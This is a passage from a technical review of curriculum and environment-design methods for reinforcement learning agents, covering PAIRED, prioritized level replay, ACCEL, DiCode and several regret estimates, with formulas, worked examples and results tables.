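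The adversary built the easiest tracks that the protagonist failed, as its reward encouraged. But the protagonist did not learn from these tracks, so their regret stayed high and the adversary had no incentive to build different ones. The proof of Theorem 10 assumes that the protagonist can always copy the antagonist. In CarRacing, the protagonist failed to do this by trial and error, although both agents used the same learning algorithm and the same tracks.

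### More varied levels and a protagonist that imitates

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main fixes. The first gave the adversary and both agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping their choices varied. The second was behavioural cloning, which trains one agent to imitate another's actions. At regular intervals, the protagonist received a penalty for action probabilities that differed from the antagonist's. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitated the protagonist.

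The table shows average results on 12 test mazes and 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. Maze results are the share of trials solved, and CarRacing results are returns.

| Training levels | Original PAIRED | With entropy bonus | Best version | Replay method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 25 blocks | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.59 (bonus and one-way cloning) | 0.64 |
| Mazes, 0 to 60 blocks | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.52 (bonus only) | 0.61 |
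| CarRacing | 26 | 498 | 641 (bonus and two-way cloning) | 531 |

The entropy bonus accounts for most of the improvement. Cloning alone raised the CarRacing return to only 129 in the one-way version and 220 in the two-way version, and it lowered the success rate in the 25-block mazes from 0.24 to 0.18. Cloning helps when the antagonist has a skill the protagonist lacks, as in CarRacing. In the sparse mazes, the two agents were about equally good, so there was less to copy. Cloning may also make shared failures more likely, since it makes the agents more alike.

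The repaired PAIRED is clearly better than the replay method in CarRacing. In the mazes it is slightly behind, though the difference for 25 blocks is within the uncertainty of five training runs. Mediratta and colleagues chose their settings partly by performance on three of the 12 test mazes and three of the 20 tracks, so these tests are not fully independent of development. It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the adversary and how much from the regret estimate. Mediratta and colleagues also tried replacing the learned adversary with random edits to stored levels, while still estimating regret by comparing two agents. In mazes, this version did worse than PAIRED with an entropy bonus. In a two-legged walking task, it did better than the original PAIRED but worse than a replay method that edits levels.

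A different repair gives the level builder information about the agent. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) describes a learned teacher that receives the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels before it designs the next training level. Its reward is the student's total improvement on those levels, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. Each teacher decision requires a full round of student training, so Li and colleagues also train a generative model to simulate how students respond. They report better results than PAIRED and other baselines when the number of training levels is limited. But PAIRED's theorems do not apply to this teacher, because its objective is broad progress rather than regret.

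### Building the maze while the agent explores

Mead and colleagues address the single delayed reward more directly. Their method, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), starts with an empty level. Because the agent sees only a small patch, the generator can fill in the visible tiles first and add more as the agent moves. It decides whether each tile is empty or holds a wall, the goal, a key or a door.

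This allows the generator to receive its reward in instalments. DEGen uses regret estimates that average a score $G_t$ over the agent's steps $t$. If the generator makes its placement number $k$ when the agent is at step $t_k$, and the episode has $T$ steps, the reward for that placement is

$$r_k = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=t_k}^{t_{k+1}-1} G_t$$

Suppose the generator fills one tile at step 10 and another at step 14. The first placement earns the sum of the scores from steps 10 to 13, divided by $T$. If several tiles need filling at the same step, only the last placement earns a reward, because no steps pass between the others. These rewards add up to the regret estimate for the episode, but each arrives soon after the placement that may have caused it. The generator also never receives credit for tiles the agent didn't see.

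Mead and colleagues compared DEGen with a generator that builds the whole maze in advance, as PAIRED's adversary does. Both used the same new regret estimate, which needs no antagonist. The figures are success rates averaged over eight hand-designed test mazes and eight training runs.

| Training method | Standard mazes | Mazes that require a key |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 |
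| Generator that builds the maze in advance | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| DEGen | 0.96 | 0.93 |

A learned adversary can therefore do far worse than random sampling, even with a good regret estimate. PAIRED performed about as well as uniform randomization in the standard mazes. Part of DEGen's advantage could come from starting the agent in random positions, which makes the levels more varied. But the generator that builds levels in advance still did worse than uniform randomization even with random starting positions.

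Even with its denser reward, DEGen did no better than uniform randomization, and generally did worse, when it used two older regret estimates. Its success depends on both the timing of the reward and what the reward measures.

Uniform randomization also looks much stronger here than in 2020. It solved Labyrinth in 51% of trials, compared with the 0% that Dennis and colleagues reported. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but agents can clearly learn more from random mazes than the original zeros suggested.

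Learned generation matters more when useful levels are rare. Mead and colleagues trained agents on larger key mazes, where random layouts seldom make the key necessary. On a 17 by 17 grid, the success rate was 0.78 with DEGen and 0.77 with the best replay method. On a 21 by 21 grid, the rates were 0.80 and 0.43. They did not report uniform randomization at these sizes, but they did for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which most random levels are unsolvable. Agents trained with uniform randomization solved none of 20 Sokoban test puzzles. The average success rate was 0.49 with DEGen and 0.51 with a replay method that edits its levels.

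However, for the same number of agent updates in the standard mazes, DEGen took almost 26 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 11 hours for uniform randomization and 6 to 7 for the replay methods. It also requires knowing which parts of the level the agent is about to see, which is simple in a grid but much harder with a robot's camera or in a three-dimensional game. Finally, the game behind Theorem 2 fixes the level before play begins, whereas DEGen's generator can respond to the agent's moves. The theorem's guarantee therefore no longer applies, and Mead and colleagues offer no replacement.

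## Replaying and editing the levels where the policy falls short

PAIRED's adversary has to learn to build hard levels while the agents keep changing. Replay methods avoid this problem by generating levels at random. The training program scores the levels it has seen and more often replays those where the agent seems to have the most to learn. This ranking essentially serves as the adversary, and it can adjust as soon as a score changes.

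### How the program picks a level

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021) introduced this approach in *Prioritized Level Replay*. When the supply of levels is unlimited, each episode has four steps:

1. The program decides at random whether to draw a new level from the generator or replay one from a buffer, a store of a few thousand earlier levels.
2. The agent plays the level, and the program updates the policy.
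3. The program scores the level. In the original method, the score measures how far the agent's returns differed from its own predictions. Later versions use regret estimates.
4. After a replay, the new score replaces the old one. A new level enters the buffer if there is room. If the buffer is full, it replaces the stored level that is least likely to be replayed, provided that its score is higher.

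The probability of replaying level $i$ combines its score rank with the time since the agent last played it:

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

The highest-scoring level has rank 1. The number of episodes so far is $c$, and $C_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played level $i$. The parameter $\rho$ sets the weight of the second term, and a smaller $\beta$ concentrates the first term on the top ranks.

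Suppose the buffer holds four levels and $\beta = 1$. Their weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add to 25/12. Dividing each weight by this total gives 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. The table adds the staleness term with $\rho = 0.3$ and invented waiting times.

| Rank | Score term | Episodes since last played | Staleness term | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.366 |
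| 2 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.213 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.234 |

The probability of choosing the fourth level is 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.234. This level has the lowest score, but it is the second most likely choice because it hasn't been played for a long time.

The staleness term matters because each score reflects the policy at the last visit. If a maze was far too hard, the agent failed as it predicted, so the score was low. The agent may since have become able to solve the maze half the time, but the score will stay low until the agent tries the maze again. Jiang and colleagues found improvements in their tests only when both terms had some weight.

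In practice, the ranking is often much steeper than in this example. With $\beta = 0.3$, a value used in later maze experiments, the four score terms would be about 0.88, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01. The top level's score falls as the agent learns it, so the level usually loses its place.

### First results on video games

The first large test used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each game, with ten training runs per method, and tested them on levels they had not seen. Replay raised the average test return by 28% over uniform sampling, and the improvement was statistically significant in ten of the games. Combining replay with a method that alters the agent's images during training increased the gain to 76%.

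The gains varied widely between games. In BigFish, the average return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, which accounts for about 12 of the 28 percentage points. In Procgen's maze game, the average return stayed at 5.5.

Replay also helped in a grid world with locked doors and hidden keys. Agents that replayed levels from a fixed set of 6,000 did better on test levels than agents that sampled uniformly from all 4 billion or so. The choice of levels to repeat can therefore matter more than the number available. However, all these results are averages over ordinary test levels, so they don't show whether replay improves the worst case.

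### Learning from replayed levels only

In the original method, the agent learns from every new random level as well as from replayed ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a robust variant that updates the policy only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new levels, but only so that the program can score them.

Discarding half of the training data can be worthwhile because random levels can pull the policy in the wrong direction. The following example adds numbers to one from their proof. The agent can choose between two mixed policies. Policy A picks at random between a specialist for Level 1 and one for Level 2, while policy B does moderately well everywhere. The best achievable return is 1 in Levels 1 and 2, and 0.3 in each of many other levels.

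| | Return in Level 1 | Return in Level 2 | Return in every other level | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policy B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A regret-maximizing adversary picks Levels 1 and 2, where both policies have the most regret. An agent that trains only on those levels prefers policy A, whose average return is 0.5, to policy B, whose average is 0.3. If half of its training uses random levels, nearly all of them are levels other than 1 and 2. Policy A's average then falls to 0.25 while policy B's stays at 0.3, so the agent prefers policy B, even though B's largest regret is higher than A's.

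Jiang and colleagues prove a general limit on this effect. Let $q$ be the share of training on random levels, and let $W$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. At equilibrium, the policy's largest regret exceeds the minimum possible by at most

$$2qW$$

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of the training uses random levels, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. With $q = 0$, the limit is 0, so the agent has a minimax-regret policy, a guarantee that the robust variant makes possible.

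The guarantee assumes an adversary that finds the levels with the highest true regret. In practice, the program uses an estimate of regret and a few thousand levels it happened to encounter. Jiang and colleagues also stress that they have not proved that training reaches an equilibrium.

### Mazes and racing tracks

The same study compared the methods in mazes and in CarRacing, with ten training runs per method. The maze results are average returns on eight kinds of test maze after 250 million steps of training in mazes with up to 25 wall blocks. The CarRacing results are average returns on the 20 Formula 1 tracks.

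| Training method | Mazes | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PAIRED's level builder with replay | 0.4 | 293 |
| Original replay method | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust replay | 0.6 | 534 |

In CarRacing, the robust variant made half as many policy updates as the original method but scored 126 points more. In the mazes, the difference after 250 million steps was within the uncertainty of the averages, but when both methods had made the same number of updates, the robust variant reached 0.7, a statistically significant improvement.

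Adding replay to PAIRED helped in both settings, but the combination still scored lower than uniform randomization in CarRacing. The random generator seems to have produced better levels than the learned one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that in these environments only a few features of a level may affect regret much, which would make random search effective.

They also recorded the lowest return from ten attempts on each track, which is closer to a worst-case measure than an average is. The robust variant had higher minimum returns than the other methods on many tracks. This supports the theory, but only for a fixed set of tracks on which nobody searched for the agent's worst failures.

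The advantage over uniform randomization depended heavily on the generator. When random mazes could have up to 50 blocks, uniform randomization and all the replay methods solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps, and uniform randomization did better than PAIRED. According to Jiang and colleagues, the uniform baseline in the original PAIRED study could place only 25 blocks. Its 0% success rate in Labyrinth and Maze may therefore be partly due to sparse training mazes.

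### Editing levels instead of waiting for them

Replay helps with rare types of level, but only if they come up at least once. A million random mazes with 50 blocks, for example, would include about 40 with the one-gap wall described earlier. Uniform randomization gives the agent one attempt at each of these, while replay can give it hundreds.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this limit with a method called ACCEL. After the agent trains on a replayed level, the program makes a copy with a few random changes, such as adding or removing blocks in a maze or moving the goal. The agent then plays the copy without learning from it, and the program scores the copy. If the score is high enough, the copy enters the buffer, where the program can later replay and edit it again.

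A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this can help. Take one particular wall of 12 blocks in an otherwise empty maze of 169 tiles. A generator that places 12 blocks at random would produce exactly this layout about once in $8 \times 10^{17}$ attempts. Now suppose that the program adds one random block at a time, keeps it if it belongs to the wall, and otherwise tries again. The first useful block takes about 169/12 attempts, the next 168/11, and the last 158. The expected total is

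$$\sum_{k=0}^{11} \frac{169-k}{12-k} \approx 499$$

So about 500 edits replace more sampling than is feasible, but this assumes that every block brings the maze closer to one that scores highly. A half-finished wall may be as easy to walk around as no wall, in which case the program has no basis for keeping it. Editing is a form of random search unless levels that differ by a few edits have similar regret, an assumption that Parker-Holder and colleagues state for ACCEL.

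ACCEL updates the policy only on replayed levels, so it has the same equilibrium guarantee as robust replay. In practice, it can search parts of the level space that random sampling would almost never reach.

### What ACCEL added in mazes and rough terrain

In the maze experiments, the random generator placed between 0 and 60 blocks, while ACCEL could also start from empty rooms. The table shows average success rates on 12 test mazes. All methods except PAIRED had five training runs and 20,000 policy updates. The PAIRED results come from the earlier study, after about 30,000 updates.

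| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.39 |
| Uniform randomization | 0.62 |
| Robust replay | 0.71 |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 0.88 |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 0.90 |

ACCEL did better because it edited levels, not because it evaluated more of them. When Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced each edited copy with an extra random level, the success rate after 10,000 updates, averaged over 11 mazes, fell from 0.79 to 0.58. An editor trained to produce high-scoring levels reached 0.74, so learning to edit did not improve on random changes.

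The agents also had to solve mazes of 51 by 51 tiles after training only on 15 by 15. ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and robust replay's agents 25%, while all the other methods failed. Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule that works in this kind of maze at any size. At 101 by 101 tiles, ACCEL's agents succeeded only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 4% for both replay and uniform randomization.

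The other main test used a simulated two-legged walker on terrain with stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Eight parameters defined each level, including the minimum and maximum stump height. These are average returns over six test terrains and ten training runs.

| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | −3 |
| Uniform randomization | 61 |
| Robust replay | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from the full range of terrain | 141 |
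| ACCEL, starting from easy terrain | 203 |

Here, easy starting levels account for more of the gain than editing does. When ACCEL started from the same random levels as replay, it gained 38 points, and starting from easy terrain added another 62. Designers can only provide easy starting levels if they know which levels are easy. An empty room is an obvious easy level for a maze, but many tasks have no equivalent.

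ACCEL did less well on extreme terrain. In a smaller version of the level space, Parker-Holder and colleagues tested agents on random terrain that combined high stumps, wide pits and very rough ground. ACCEL's agents succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for robust replay. This is a large relative gain, but the agents were still far from reliable.

Editing can also make the buffer less varied. In a small grid world with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a 4,000-level buffer with no new random levels to a 10,000-level buffer with a 10% share of them. In the smaller buffer, more of the top-scoring levels descended from only ten ancestors, and agents trained with it did worse in testing. A lineage that scores well can displace levels that are hard in other ways, so ACCEL still needs some random levels.

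### The price of looking before training

Robust replay and ACCEL use some episodes only to score levels. In the robust-replay experiments, the program replayed a level half of the time, so each training episode required one scoring episode on average. ACCEL's maze version replayed levels 80% of the time and scored one edited copy after each replay, so each training episode required an average of 1.25 scoring episodes, one for the copy and 0.25 for new random levels.

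With Parker-Holder and colleagues' settings, 20,000 policy updates take about 164 million environment steps if every episode is used for training, as in uniform randomization. They report 327 million steps for robust replay and 369 million for ACCEL, which matches the ratios above. On the walker, robust replay took 1.96 billion steps and ACCEL took 2.07 billion.

The ACCEL experiments compared methods after equal numbers of updates, which gave uniform randomization less than half as much simulated experience as ACCEL. Uniform randomization might have narrowed the gap with the same number of steps. The earlier comparison between uniform randomization and robust replay used equal numbers of steps, and replay still performed better in both the 25-block mazes and CarRacing.

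The effect on computing time is less consistent. Training for 250 million maze steps took Jiang and colleagues about 40 hours on a graphics processor with uniform randomization, 100 with replay and 160 with PAIRED. In CarRacing, replay and uniform randomization both took about 18 hours. In the later maze experiments by Mead and colleagues, the replay methods were faster than uniform randomization for the same number of updates. The method requires extra environment steps, but running time also depends on the software and episode length.

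### Choosing the task as well as the level

All these methods keep the task fixed and change only the level. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, apply robust replay and ACCEL to pairs of a task and a level. Each task is a short instruction, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". A small state machine tracks which steps the agent has completed and gives a reward at the end. The buffer stores each task with its level, because a task can be easy in one level and impossible in another.

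When the program drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Many tasks mentioned objects missing from the level. Agents trained with uniform randomization solved almost no problems, while both replay and ACCEL trained capable agents. Their buffers filled with solvable pairs, since only a solvable pair can have high regret in this setting.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then restricted the generator to objects present in the level, which raised the share of solvable problems to 83.4%. Uniform randomization now did as well as the other methods, with a success rate of about 92% on hand-designed test problems. Replay and ACCEL improved by only 1% to 3%. Most of their earlier advantage had therefore come from avoiding impossible problems, which a better generator can also do.

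ACCEL's edits can change either the level or the task in a pair, such as by adding a room to the level or a step to the task. Another kind of edit uses an attempt that ended partway through the task. It either makes the step the agent reached the new goal or starts a new problem from the point where the agent stopped. Performance dropped significantly when Furelos-Blanco and colleagues disabled either the level edits or the task edits. Mutations normally combined 7 to 10 edits, and reducing them to a single edit lowered performance by about 40%. This may be because one change often makes no useful difference when the task and the level have to fit together.

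Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also drew a large random set of problems and measured each agent's success rate on the ones where it did worst. ACCEL and replay performed about equally well over the whole set, but ACCEL did better on the hardest problems.

### Levels written as computer code

ACCEL can only adjust features that the designers built into the level generator. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) have a language model write levels as Python programs instead. Their method, DiCode, trains agents for Craftax, a survival game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. A program can change the map, the agent's starting equipment and rules such as how much damage an attack does.

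DiCode creates each new level from an existing one that the agent solves at least half of the time. The existing level must also have no descendants yet, or only ones that the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these levels, DiCode favours those with high learnability, which is the success rate multiplied by the failure rate and peaks when the agent succeeds half of the time. The language model receives a description of the chosen level and the agent's success rates, describes a new level in words, and then writes the code. A short trial run removes programs that crash, and the rest join the training batch. DiCode later replays these levels using the formula above, with learnability as the score.

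Random editing makes small changes and relies on similar levels having similar regret. A language model can make a large but deliberate change, such as giving the agent a sword so that it can practise fighting before it has learned to make one. The quality of the curriculum then depends on how accurately the language model captures the workings of the game and the agent's weaknesses.

The agent also needs an incentive to practise the intended skill. Craftax gives frequent small rewards for actions such as eating, and agents tended to collect these instead of pursuing a level's goal. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's latest average return in the full game. Without the bonus, the language model could not distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring.

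Mitsides and colleagues report that DiCode achieved a 17% higher average return than the strongest competing method, and that its agents won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won. DiCode therefore seems able to create intermediate steps that other curricula lack. But it spends 20% of its simulation time on the full game and trains on new levels before they have a score, so the equilibrium result for robust replay does not apply. It aims to prepare an agent for one known game rather than to limit regret across a whole level space.

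## How regret is estimated, and when random sampling does as well

Replay and editing both rank levels by a score that should approximate regret. The program can measure the policy's return by running it on the level a few times. The best achievable return is harder to find, because that requires an optimal policy for the level. In a small maze, a shortest-path search provides one. In a driving game or a physics simulation, the program would have to train a separate agent for each level, which would take far more computation than the training it is meant to improve. PAIRED uses a second agent instead. Replay methods usually estimate regret from the agent's own predictions, and these estimates can be so poor that the curriculum does no better than random sampling.

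### Two estimates from the agent's own predictions

While the agent learns to act, it also learns a value function, $V(o_t)$, which predicts the return it will collect from step $t$ onwards, given its observation $o_t$. The prediction error at each step is

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A positive error means that the attempt is going better than the agent predicted one step earlier.

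Positive value loss averages the pleasant surprises over an episode of $T$ steps. For each step $t$, it first adds up the errors from there to the end:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later errors. A negative total counts as 0, so the score is

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max(0, A_t)$$

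Maximum Monte Carlo compares the predictions with the agent's own record in the level:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\right)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest return the agent has collected on that level. Mead and colleagues point out that this estimate works only if all the reward arrives at the end of the episode, because $R_{\max}$ covers the whole episode while $V(o_t)$ covers only the remaining steps.

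A simplified calculation, which is not in the papers, shows what the two estimates measure. Suppose a level is solvable, success earns a reward of 1 at the end, and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$. The agent succeeds with probability $p$ and cannot tell during an attempt whether it will succeed, so the accurate prediction is $p$ at every step. Once the agent has succeeded at least once, maximum Monte Carlo equals $1-p$, which is the true regret. Positive value loss averages $p(1-p)$, because a success exceeds the prediction by $1-p$ and a failure counts as 0.

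Now suppose that the agent sees too little of its surroundings to tell easy levels from hard ones, and predicts 0.7 everywhere.

| Success rate | True regret | PVL, accurate predictions | PVL, always predicts 0.7 | MaxMC, accurate predictions | MaxMC, always predicts 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
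| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

With the poor value function, positive value loss rises with the success rate and is highest for levels the agent has mastered, while maximum Monte Carlo gives the same score to every level the agent has ever solved. Even with accurate predictions, both estimates are 0 for a solvable level that the agent always fails, where the true regret is 1, because the agent never does better than predicted and its highest return on that level is 0.

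### Scores that favour mastered levels

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether something like this happens in practice. Their main environment, JaxNav, simulates a wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting walls. The robot gets the goal's direction and laser range readings, but no map.

Rutherford and colleagues took the best agent from training with replay and maximum Monte Carlo, ran it on random levels, and collected 2,500 of them, with 250 in each of ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared two regret estimates, maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, with its success rates. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate and was unrelated to learnability, their name for $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but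 it was so noisy that mastered levels often scored as high as levels the agent solved half the time. They suspect that poor value predictions cause this, because the agent sees so little of each level.

The comparison uses a single trained agent and measures its success rate rather than its regret. But in a solvable level, more success generally means less regret, so a regret estimate should fall as the success rate rises.

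The levels that replay and ACCEL stored had a mean learnability of only 0.01 to 0.02 over training, whichever regret estimate they used, and the agent's median success rate on them was at least 0.95. Random levels also had a mean learnability of 0.01, though for an agent trained with a different method. Ranking levels by estimated regret therefore does not seem to have found levels the agent could learn more from than random ones.

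In a version of JaxNav with four robots that have to avoid each other, neither replay nor ACCEL beat uniform randomization. One would expect this if the scores carry little information about where the agent can improve. Selecting levels by such a score is roughly the same as selecting them at random, but takes more computation, and it is worse than random if the score favours levels the agent has already mastered.

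### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, doesn't use the value function to choose levels. It repeats three steps:

1. The program draws a large batch of random levels, runs the current policy in each for 2,000 steps, and records the success rate $p$.
2. It computes $p(1-p)$ for every level and keeps the highest-scoring ones.
3. For a fixed number of updates, the agent trains on levels drawn uniformly from this buffer, in some environments mixed with new random levels. The program then discards the buffer and starts again.

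In JaxNav, the program drew 5,000 levels, kept 100, and refreshed them every 50 updates. In Minigrid, the grid mazes from the earlier sections, it drew 25,000 levels, kept 1,000, and refreshed them every 100 updates. Half of each Minigrid training batch consisted of new random levels.

The formula comes from Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed for two simple learning problems that choosing the level with the highest $p(1-p)$ gives the largest expected improvement at each training step. An informal justification is that $p$ is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. The levels the method selected had a mean learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25, and the agent solved them 59% of the time on average.

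Replacing maximum Monte Carlo with learnability inside replay and ACCEL also improved both methods, which suggests that the score was their main weakness. Rutherford and colleagues also tried giving an equal score to every level that the agent solves sometimes but not always. This did worse than $p(1-p)$ but better than all the existing adaptive methods they compared in JaxNav and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with changing rules. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out levels that the agent always solves or always fails.

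The Sampling for Learnability paper also tested an idealized version of its method that scored levels by failure rate, $1-p$, where $p$ is the success rate. It drew only levels known to be solvable, which makes the score close to true regret. In single-robot JaxNav, this was the only method to match Sampling for Learnability both on each policy's worst levels and on hand-designed levels. So the theory behind regret holds up well where regret can be measured. When the same score could also select unsolvable levels, performance was poor, because those levels have a failure rate of 1 and rank highest.

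### What learnability gives up

For a solvable level with a reward of 1 for success, learnability and regret give quite different rankings:

| Success rate | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

A regret-maximizing adversary would pick the level that the policy always fails. Learnability ranks that level last, tied with the levels that the policy has mastered. Learnability also gives equal scores to levels with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, although their regrets differ by a factor of nine.

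If a policy always solves 99% of the levels and always fails the other 1%, all of them solvable, its largest regret is 1, the worst possible. But its learnability is 0 on every level, so the score doesn't rank the failed levels above the mastered ones. The equilibrium argument for minimax regret relies on an adversary that would switch to the failed levels. Sampling for Learnability has no such adversary, so it gives up the minimax guarantee on exactly the levels where the policy does worst.

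How much this matters in practice is less clear. Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo also score 0 in levels the agent has never solved, if the predictions are accurate, so methods that use them don't have the guarantee either. An agent that never reaches the goal may also have little to learn from a level, at least when all the reward comes at the end. Practice on other levels can raise the success rate from 0 to 0.1, which gives the level a positive learnability score. But this may not happen, and a small success rate is easy to miss. A policy that solves a level once in 100 attempts will fail all of its first ten attempts about 90% of the time.

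Regret is hard to estimate because repeated failure looks the same whether a level is impossible or the agent just hasn't learned to solve it yet. Sometimes solvability can be checked separately. In a maze, for example, a search program can check whether a path to the goal exists.

Rutherford and colleagues also considered learnability only in deterministic environments where the agent either succeeds or fails. If a coin toss decided a level's outcome, the level's learnability would stay at 0.25 even though no policy could improve the success rate. For tasks with graded rewards, they suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts.

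### Testing each policy on its own worst levels

Most earlier comparisons used a handful of hand-designed mazes. These show whether an agent can handle layouts that people find interesting, but the choice of mazes is arbitrary, and a dozen can easily favor one method by chance. They also don't test the central claim for regret-based training, which is about each policy's worst level. Different policies may fail on different levels, and a fixed set of mazes may include none of those levels.

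Rutherford and colleagues instead draw 10,000 random solvable levels and run each policy ten times in every level. They then rerun each policy on the $\alpha$% of levels where it did worst and report its average success rate from the rerun. Statisticians call the average over the worst part of a distribution the conditional value at risk. With $\alpha = 1$, the average covers each policy's worst 100 levels, and with $\alpha = 100$, it is the ordinary average over all levels.

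The second run is necessary because a policy can do badly on some levels by chance alone. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in every level. After ten attempts at each of 10,000 levels, its success rate on the worst 100 would average about 58%. If it were run again on those 100 levels, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar averages over the full set of levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst x% of levels for a wide range of x. In Minigrid, most methods performed about equally on the hand-designed mazes, the older kind of test, but Sampling for Learnability did significantly better than all the others on the worst levels. In XLand-Minigrid, it beat both replay and uniform randomization on the worst levels and on the usual evaluation tasks. With four robots, Sampling for Learnability again did best when Rutherford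 and colleagues tested the policies on hand-designed maps and 100 random ones.

The advantage depended on how difficult the levels were. When Minigrid test levels contained at most 30 walls instead of 60, all methods, including uniform randomization, performed very similarly. In JaxNav, Sampling for Learnability kept its lead even when the wall limit was halved, probably because steering a robot around even a few obstacles is hard.

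This test is much closer to a worst-case measure than a set of mazes is, but it still draws its levels at random. Most samples of 10,000 levels would not include the rare one-gap wall from the first section, so a policy that always fails on it could still get a perfect score.

### An estimate that counts lost ground

In January 2026, Mead and colleagues proposed a new regret estimate, maximised negative advantage. They argue that positive value loss gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than it expected, whereas in hard levels it more often does worse. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good attempt, which is unlikely in the hardest levels.

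Their estimate uses moments when the agent was in a promising position and then lost it. Suppose an agent's expected return is 0.4 at the start of a level and rises to 0.8 partway through, but the agent then takes a wrong turn and fails. If the level is deterministic and the predictions of return are accurate, a better policy could deliberately reach the promising position and then act as the current policy does. The best achievable return is therefore at least 0.8, and the regret is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discount, positive value loss for this failed attempt would be 0.

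In general, the program starts at step $t$ and looks $n$ steps ahead. For each step $m$ on the way, it adds the rewards collected since $t$ to the predicted return from there:

$$Q_m = \sum_{k=t}^{t+m-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k + \gamma^m V(s_{t+m})$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $s_{t+m}$ is the agent's situation after $m$ more steps. The lost ground is the highest of these values minus the last one:

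$$G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le m \le n} Q_m - Q_n$$

The final score averages this difference over all steps of the episode and over different values of $n$, with less weight on larger values.

Because the estimate still relies on predictions, an overly optimistic agent can produce a high score in an unsolvable level. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to 0 if the agent has never solved the level. This removes unsolvable levels, but it also removes solvable ones that the agent has always failed, as learnability does.

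The table shows average success rates on the hand-designed standard mazes, key mazes and Sokoban puzzles that Mead and colleagues used to test DEGen.

| Training method | Standard mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Replay, positive value loss | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
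| Replay, maximised negative advantage | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, maximised negative advantage | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

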